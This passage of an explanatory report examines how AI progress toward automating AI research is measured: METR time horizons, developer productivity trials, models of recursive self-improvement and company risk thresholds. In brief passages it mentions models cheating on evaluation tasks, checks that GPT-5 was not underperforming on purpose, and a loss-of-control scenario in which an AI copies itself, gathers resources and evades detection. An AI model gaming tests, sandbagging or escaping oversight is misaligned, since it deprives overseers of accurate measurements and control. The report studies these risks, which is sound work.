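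The choice of success rate matters as much as the choice of trend. If the planner worries only about AI that succeeds 80% of the time, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as large as it was for Opus 4.5, the date moves later by another 3.4 doublings. That adds ten months at the fast rate or two years at the slow one.

### Which dangers need long tasks

METR measures long tasks because some routes to catastrophe, such as the automation of AI research, require them. An AI research project involves weeks of experiments whose results determine what to try next, so an agent that loses track of its work after an hour cannot run one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, agents doing this research could compress many years of progress into months, leaving governments and safety researchers very little time to react.

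Loss of control is another danger. An AI that acted against its developer would probably have to copy itself, obtain money and computers, and avoid detection for a long time. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) includes among the organisation's aims better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

A model with a short time horizon could still be dangerous in other ways that need much less autonomy. Someone trying to make a pathogen can do the long work themselves and ask an AI only for short pieces of advice. Many attacks also divide into short, independent jobs, such as checking thousands of computers for the same known flaw. METR deliberately doesn't count this as a long task, just as it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks done a thousand times.

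For dangers that require long autonomous work, the time horizon is better at ruling danger out than at showing that it has arrived. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so a model that cannot finish a day-long task is unlikely to manage a covert operation lasting weeks, but success on the task doesn't show that a model could manage the operation. Ruling danger out this way only works if the model performs as well as it can in the test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the evaluation of GPT-5 as an assessment of catastrophic loss of control. In that evaluation, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to establish that the measurements were not misleading.

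### Objections and METR's replies

METR has very few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took humans eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR could not tell how much longer tasks would have to be for the model to fail, which is why the upper end of its interval for the model's time horizon was 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

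METR responded with new tasks and the warning about results above 16 hours. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

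Cheating can distort the estimates even more. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. The gap is over four and a half doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at the slow rate. METR did not consider the figures robust. Neither scoring method is clearly right, because counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

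The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is unreliability, and that the results concern software rather than general intelligence. METR replies to the first objection that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The seven seconds in the illustration above suggest how short the tasks might have to be. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is a reasonable basis for forecasting dates, but a company deciding whether to let an agent work without supervision also needs to know how long those horizons are.

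METR's time horizon measurements focus on software. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests whether the pattern holds in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The focus on software matters less for automated AI research, which is largely programming, than for an AI that would have to deceive people or run a business.

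In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's tasks and says the people it timed were a small and biased sample. In the tasks, an agent never has to work with or against other agents, rarely has limited resources, and seldom faces consequences for a mistake. METR listed these differences from real work in its original paper and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also says that its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone already familiar with a project, so a task that takes them two hours may take an experienced employee much less time.

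OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Those figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

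Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But the horizon near 50% must have more than doubled in the seven months from March to October, because OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Fitting METR's type of curve to the four success rates gives a doubling time of three to five months. This is a rough calculation from estimated task lengths, and researchers may have changed what they delegate, but it suggests that METR's chart is much more misleading about the level of AI's abilities on real work than about their rate of growth.

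METR's November tests of judgement suggest a similar gap in level. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told *MIT Technology Review* that trends on tasks this hard to check will remain difficult to establish.

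### Who has acted on it

The time horizon has changed what people believe. An engineer at Google DeepMind called it many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* abandoned a forecast after the results for Opus 4.6, because it no longer seemed likely that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on AI risk for governments. The report also cites FRI's work, but neither case is evidence that a decision changed.

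METR's evaluation of GPT-5 was better placed to affect a decision, because METR did it before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI still released GPT-5 in August 2025. The evaluation could have been worth doing anyway if OpenAI would have delayed the release had METR measured a time horizon of, say, 100 hours, but the evaluation is not evidence that OpenAI would have.

The clearest change is that METR has spent much of 2026 looking for measures that do not run out of hard tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending it on an AI or on a human achieves the same improvement. METR has also begun to examine AI companies from the inside, as in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

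A developer could tie a safeguard to the time horizon, for example by promising stronger monitoring for any model above 40 hours. In August 2025, GPT-5 would clearly have been below that threshold, because the top of its interval was eight hours on METR's later, larger set of tasks. Six months later, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the developer could not have known whether the promise applied. It would have had to decide in advance what to do when the interval included 40 hours. The cautious rule would be to add the monitoring unless the whole interval was below 40 hours.

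## Trials of how much AI speeds up software developers

A company can't tell from a model's time horizon how much faster its staff will work. Even if a model can finish half of all 12-hour tasks, people still have to write its instructions, wait for the results, check them and fix the failures. METR (2026) noted in January that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require data on how long people spend on each of these steps. A randomised trial avoids this conversion by timing people's work with and without AI.

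### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

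The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. They had defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

| | Change in completion time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
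| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%) |

On these figures, a job that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took 48. They predicted reasonably well which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing.

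Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable and lacked background knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

The result applies to experts using early-2025 tools on mature code. Becker and colleagues say that it is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might help even these developers. METR (2025) discussed the risk that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were generally useless. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he found a slowdown plausible for those tasks and models, but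 expected people to read much more into it. The tools soon changed, too. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon about twelve times as long.

### The tasks missing from the follow-up

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The interval for returning developers runs from 38% shorter to 9% longer, and the interval for new developers runs from 15% shorter to 9% longer, so AI may have slowed either group slightly.

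METR regards even these estimates as unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

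Suppose 100 tasks would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the other 60. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, it contains 20 of those and all 60 of the others, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and expects the problem to grow as AI improves. This is a serious weakness in a study meant to warn of fast AI progress, because the trial will miss more of the speed-up as the speed-up grows. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and others in which it chooses the tasks. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests giving engineers AI and timing them on tasks that people have already done without it, such as those behind METR's time horizons. Nobody would have to give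 up AI, but those tasks are tidier than real work.

### More code, fewer releases

Field studies avoid the recruitment problem by observing people who have chosen to use AI, but they give up random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that did not limit spending on AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. The average active developer wrote 2.09 times as many pull requests a month in April 2026 (44.3) as in early 2025 (21.2).

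Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of about 14% and 18%. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual level, though both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable, so its gains are probably best treated as an upper bound for the industry.

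The gains were also larger in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect might be zero. This fits the METR trial, in which experts on old and complex projects got no benefit from AI.

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows output after developers adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

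| Output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review changes, combine them and decide when a program is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how tight a limit this sets, suppose a release depends equally on code and on human review:

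output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code rises 2.8 times and review stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, and the data cannot show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which matters most for AI research.

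### Three measures of uplift

AI also changes which tasks people choose. In an explanation of this published by METR in May (METR 2026), the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill distinguish uplift on old tasks (those people did before AI), uplift on new tasks (those people choose once they have AI) and uplift in the value of people's output.

In one of their examples, adapted here to a ten-hour day, a developer writes documents and pull requests. A document always takes one hour. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is √(documents × pull requests), so the developer does best by spending five hours on each kind of work. That yields five documents and one pull request without AI, and five of each with it.

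| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (5 documents, 1 pull request) | 10 hours without AI ÷ 6 hours with it | 1.67 times |
| Value | √(5 × 5) ÷ √(5 × 1) | 2.24 times |
| New tasks (5 documents, 5 pull requests) | 30 hours without AI ÷ 10 hours with it | 3 times |

Uplift on old tasks understates the benefit of AI because it ignores the gain from switching to work that AI has made quicker. Uplift on new tasks overstates the benefit because the developer would never have spent 25 hours on five pull requests without AI. The gap between the two measures can be enormous. In *Formal Uplift*, the technical note behind the post, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them started building personal apps with an AI agent. Each app would once have taken months, so the time saved was huge, but he had never thought the apps worth months of effort. They call such work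 a "Cadillac task".

According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, Toby Ord criticised the economists' assumptions about utility functions, which describe how much people value each combination of tasks. The economists acknowledged simplifying, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

The note's main assumption is that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. In the example above, if the value of a day's work were documents × pull requests, without the square root, the developer would make the same choices, but value would rise fivefold, well above the supposed maximum of three. If extra output quickly lost its value, the uplift in value could fall below 1.67.

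The ordering holds in both cases if "uplift in value" means how many times as long the developer would need without AI to do an equally valuable day's work, which is still 2.24. The economists' answer applies to value measured in time, one of the definitions in their note, but not always to value measured in revenue or scientific results. Anyone using these measures to estimate the pace of AI research has to say which kind of value they mean.

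The ordering also holds only if people know where AI helps them, and the developers in the 2025 trial did not. The economists accept that such mistakes could reverse the ordering. Changes in people's choice of tasks also make METR's two trials hard to compare, a problem Cunningham (2025) anticipated before the second results came out.

### From faster coding to greater danger

Joel Becker, one of the 2025 trial's two lead authors, is the METR researcher who blogs as joelbkr. He has a low opinion of studies of outdated AI systems, but he also calls for more trials on real technical work. These views are compatible if the trials are a way of tracking a trend towards automated AI research. He also asks for repeated surveys of technical workers, and admits that much of METR's work to date falls far short of what the subject needs.

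A single trial, by contrast, can mislead people about the future if they assume AI will stay as it is. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that most academic forecasts of AI's economic effects make this assumption. He compares collecting data on AI's effects without a theory of how they will change to collecting Covid samples without studying how epidemics spread. Someone who concluded from the 2025 slowdown that AI companies were years from speeding up their own research would have relied on a result about tools that were out of date within months.

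Even a current and accurate trial leaves most of the route to catastrophe unmeasured. The developers it studies are not AI researchers, who may have better models and newer code. Coding is also only part of research. METR (2026) addressed this in July, starting from an eightfold rise in the average code output of Anthropic's contributors. Its model relates the rise in code output, M, to how much faster AI makes coding, g, and to the uplift in researchers' work as a whole, U:

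M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Suppose researchers spent a third of their time on code before AI. If they now produce eight times as much code and σ is 1, their work as a whole is worth 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much. The answer is also 2 if σ is 2, and about 1.9 if σ is 0.5. METR likewise concludes that σ makes little difference. The share of time spent on code matters much more, since a share of one half would make their work worth 2.8 times as much.

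Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of AI progress, because their experiments also need computing power, and faster coding doesn't supply more chips. AI companies' own measures of automated research and models of self-improvement address the link between productivity and AI progress more directly than any trial of software developers. Faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe only if safeguards fail to keep up, and safety researchers use the same coding tools.

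### Why self-reports mislead

The trial's most useful contribution to safety so far may be its evidence about the accuracy of self-reports, which AI companies use to judge how much their models speed up research. Anthropic's assessments of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each included a survey of fewer than 20 people, and its assessment of Claude Mythos used a poll of 130. If staff are as wrong about AI's effect as the developers in the trial were, such surveys could be badly misleading.

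METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. METR reviewed the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The respondents were not a representative sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

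METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. A company could use this advice when setting its safeguards. For example, it might plan to tighten security once AI doubles its researchers' output. Developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Researchers who made the same error would report a doubling when the true uplift was only about 1.3. The company would then act too early, which is expensive but fairly safe. The outcome could be worse if the trial had taught managers to distrust their staff and they dismissed an accurate report. The error measured in early 2025 is weak evidence of its size today, so a company would have to measure it again.

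### Who still reads the code

The field studies are also relevant to safety because they include data on code review, one way people can catch an AI's mistakes or deliberate sabotage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse, but this measure would miss flaws that nobody noticed.

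*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for the same pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of others, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how people treat its code. Public projects may also differ from the private code companies use to train their most capable models. An AI company could check its own records with little effort, and could require a person to read any change that affects how it trains or monitors its models.

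## Measures and models of AI automating AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results may speed it up again. Whether this happens is the economic question about AI most closely tied to catastrophic risk, because the answer determines how long people have to prepare. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous capability is two years away and a safeguard against it needs 18 months of work. If AI research starts to run twice as fast, the capability arrives in 12 months, six months before the safeguard. AI could also speed up work on the safeguard, but if it doubles the speed of only half of that work, because the rest is negotiation, inspection or legislation, the safeguard takes 13.5 months and still arrives after the capability.

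Oversight also becomes harder. In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can build their own successors without help. Any flaw in how people secure and monitor one generation would then matter for the next.

### When self-improvement accelerates

In 1965 I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" was then certain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it isn't: each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

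improvement in A per year = (research effort)^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. λ measures how much faster discoveries come when research effort rises. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, doubling A halves its percentage growth rate.

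Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets those chips do twice as much research, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of research effort and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table's assumptions are that β is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

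| λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |

With λ at 1.2, the doublings would shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. The shrinking doublings in the AI 2027 forecast also add up to a finite time. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but the model doesn't predict where. The second doubling takes about the same time in all three rows, so the three cases would be hard to tell apart early on.

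### Linked loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. The first runs between fields of research such as software and hardware, since better AI can help design better chips. The second runs through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. For example, a company whose AI improves can buy more chips. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

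Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can accelerate it together. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research in its own field by 0.7% and research in the other field by 0.4%. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each field runs 1.1% faster, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

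Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks if AI took over further tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it cannot show how many years from today a singularity would occur.

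80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the algorithmic feedback loop might take a few months, while the others may take five to 20 years. A law can take effect within five years, as the EU's AI Act did, so the algorithmic loop is the most likely to move faster than governments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimated that software has improved faster than the research effort needed to sustain that improvement has grown. If that holds, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create much better ones within months, even without more computing power.

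### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Forethought's estimate concerns full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present, when AI does only part of the research and doubling A does not double research effort. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, and they break the loop into links that can be measured separately.

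One link is the return to research, λ ÷ β. During steady progress it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and the two inputs to research effort, staff and chips, have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at 1. Another link is how much better a model gets when algorithms improve. They measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

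The last link is how much each extra point adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence on it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how much each point would have to add to keep progress from slowing. With a return of 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, so each of the 4.5 points must add roughly 15%.

They compare this with what Anthropic's staff have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. In 2026 staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Staff would have had to report roughly a ninefold gain to reach 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and a true twofold gain would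 be only 4% per point.

They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary, so the margin behind this conclusion is less certain than it looks. The table applies their formula to several estimates they list, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per ECI point |
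|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the latest eight points, each added 19%, which is above the threshold in every row. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

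A second method in the same paper is more reassuring. Older research on running AI models suggests that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If a company spends its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running those AI researchers shows how much its research depends on them. For each point to raise total research effort by 15%, that share would have to be at least half. Companies do not publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so this may soon change.

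An acceleration could also start and then stall. If training involves two processes that use equal compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency would at most double, even if that process eventually needed no compute. Experiments could be another bottleneck, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on work other than final training runs. Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale, so they would help little without more training compute.

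Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be concentrated in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It might hardly show up in economic growth but could still be dangerous, because skill at software is enough for some kinds of cyberattack.

Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their calibration very loose and a first draft. In METR's 2025 pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Either figure is high enough to justify preparing. A better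 estimate would most help someone deciding how much to spend on preparations or when to slow down.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic argued in its June report that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up development inside a company. In September it published a prototype R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

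According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July Anthropic sampled a fifth of its activity every week, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic also compared these with January's tasks and found no increase in entirely new work done by people. If staff had moved to work that the index left out, the index would have exaggerated how much AI had taken over.

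The index does not measure how much faster AI makes research. If tasks led by Claude took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would run 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If AI also cut a third off the time for tasks at AL3, about 64% of the total, research would run 1.9 times as fast. The 26% figure is compatible with either speed-up, or with a smaller one if supervising Claude takes a lot of time. A jump from 1% to 26% can also make progress look more sudden than it is. If many tasks were already just short of AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them up together.

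Claude helped rate its own contribution, so any mistake it makes about that contribution goes into the index. Anthropic also has reasons to favor either a high or a low figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its June report (Nolan, 2026), and a high figure might impress investors as well as support its warnings. But in a safety assessment, a high figure could mean extra work.

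Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000 a year. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently considers the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure research output, and its agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

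The amount of code a company writes is also an unreliable guide to its research productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output might mean a doubling of research productivity, but he says some of his colleagues disagree. A commenter on his post pointed out that if half of researchers' work was not coding, and that half was a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled without waste. Either the non-coding work is not a strict bottleneck, or much of the extra code adds little to research.

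Some independent evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. People had made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% speedup had taken people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder reports that the AI agents made only small contributions. This is a single problem that people had already worked on heavily, but the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of how much AI helped them.

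| Measure | Who rates it | Reported result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | An agent based on Claude | 26% in August | How much faster research goes |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | The staff themselves | About 4 times as productive | Whether staff can judge this |
| Agent spending at OpenAI | OpenAI | About $600 a day per median researcher | What the money achieves |
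| NanoGPT contest | METR | Small contributions | Whether it resembles work on large models |

None of these measures isolates the effect of better AI on later AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which presents a rival model of the loop, makes the same criticism of existing evaluations. A company could test for this effect by giving some research teams a new model and others the previous one, then comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such a trial. They also suggest a much easier option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would give some idea of whether chips or people limit progress.

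Anthropic's other figures concern oversight and safety research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. These figures indicate how much of the checking AI already does, but the count of blocked actions excludes any harmful ones the monitor missed. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Automation might therefore help safety work more than it helps other research, but safety work starts with a small share of the compute.

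### Thresholds for automated research

These measurements can directly inform decisions, because safety frameworks include thresholds for automated research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model was not close to replacing an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy by then, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

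METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists faults in Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, so even a unanimous result could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered. The survey's title named the safety level that the results might trigger, and its key question was about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, because developers in its trial had misjudged the effect on theirs.

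METR's main objection was to the threshold itself. An AI that ran every experiment and wrote all the code while people chose the direction would not have fully automated research, but it could still speed up progress enormously. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

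METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement about the five respondents as a result of the review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not. A worse verdict might not have had much more effect. According to the Risk Report, Anthropic would have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive if it became less confident about the model's limits. This duty is useful, but much weaker than a promise to stop training or restrict the model.

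Anthropic has also tested for a sustained twofold acceleration, which partly addresses METR's objection because AI can double the speed of research without fully automating it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

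In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is consistent with AI falling short of the threshold. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast and extra staff and chips make it 1.33 times as fast, the two together double the pace. To apply its test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would be working without AI, which nobody can observe. METR had a high level of access for its assessment, but says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster.

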